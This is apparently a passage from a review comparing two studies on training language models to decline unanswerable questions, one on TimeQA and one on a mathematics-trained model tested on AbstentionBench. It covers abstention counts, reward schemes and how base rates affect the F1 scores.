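Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, found the opposite failure with questions about time. Their training set, TimeQA, pairs a long passage with a question such as who a person was married to in a given year. Some questions have no answer, for example because the couple had already divorced. They trained Qwen2.5 models either by ordinary fine-tuning or with rewards, after a short stage of copying a stronger model's reasoning. The table shows the results when models trained on the easier half of TimeQA were tested on SQuAD 2.0's questions about passages and MMLU's exam questions.

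| Model and training | SQuAD, correct abstentions (of 1,531) | SQuAD, mistaken abstentions | MMLU, correct abstentions (of 240) | MMLU, mistaken abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 1,266 | 1,047 | 18 | 103 |
| 1.5B, fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 | 28 | 133 |
| 1.5B, rewards | 11 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 7B, none | 193 | 19 | 17 | 60 |
| 7B, fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 | 42 | 92 |

Training with rewards nearly eliminated declining on both sets, even though the scheme rewarded correct abstentions and the model had improved at TimeQA. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ability to decline is hard to transfer to new domains. Ordinary fine-tuning gave more mixed results. The larger model went from declining 13 per cent of the unanswerable SQuAD questions to declining 69 per cent, a substantial improvement even allowing for the extra mistakes. SQuAD resembles TimeQA in that the answer is either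 in an attached passage or missing from it. On exam questions, which have no such passage, the same model still failed to decline more than four-fifths of those it should have.

Arora and colleagues report a much more hopeful result. They tested the 4-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics with 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, on subjects from history to medicine. Its average F1 score for declining rose from 0.472 at the setting for c = 0.2 to 0.677 at the most careful setting. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general chat model of the same size, scored 0.590.

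### Why the two results differ

The reward schemes taught different lessons. This table leaves out Zhou and colleagues' small extra reward for putting the answer in the right format.

| Reply in training | Zhou and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Declining a question with no answer | 1 | Did not arise |
| Declining a question that has an answer | 0 | c |
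| Wrong answer | 0, or part credit for shared words | 0 |

In the temporal study, a model that could not work out an answerable question gained nothing by declining, while a guess might earn part credit. Training therefore taught the model to check whether the passage lacked an answer, which is of little use with an exam question. In the mathematics study, every training problem had an answer, and the model received a reward of c for declining any of them. It therefore did best to decide whether to decline based on its own chance of success, which is relevant to any subject.

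The share of unanswerable questions also affected the temporal study. In the easier half of TimeQA it was 12.4 per cent, so always declining would have scored an average of 0.124, while always answering would have scored about 1.75 times the model's accuracy on answerable questions. Answering was therefore better for any model with an accuracy above 7 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the break-even accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, ignoring part credit. The model, whose exact-match rate on the original data had been 43 per cent, began declining every question. This looks like the collapse that Arora and colleagues found in their mazes. GracefulRL might have prevented it, but nobody has tried it on TimeQA.

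The mathematics model's test prompt also offered "I don't know" as a reply and, at the best setting, included an instruction to avoid guessing. The chat model went through the benchmark's usual procedure. The Abstain-R1 result raises the question of how the chat model would have done with the same instructions, which this comparison doesn't answer. The researchers also counted abstentions differently, by exact wording for the mathematics model and with another language model as the judge for the chat model.

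In the AbstentionBench sample, 44.7 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would have a precision of 0.447, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.62. The chat model scores below this baseline, and the careful mathematics model scores only a little above it. (The published figures are averages over 20 datasets, so the comparison is approximate.) When unanswerable questions are common, a model can raise its F1 score by declining more often, even if it can't tell them from answerable ones very well. However, the benchmark also penalises the mathematics model for something its training encouraged, which is declining questions that are hard but answerable.

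The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. A general readiness to decline carried over from mathematics to other subjects when the prompt called for it, but there is weaker evidence that the model also recognised which questions to decline. In the temporal study, what the larger model learned carried over mainly to questions that worked in the same way as those in its training. The studies also used models of different sizes and starting points. No experiment has yet trained one model with both reward schemes, tested it on the same new questions, and reported the number of good answers lost alongside the abstentions.
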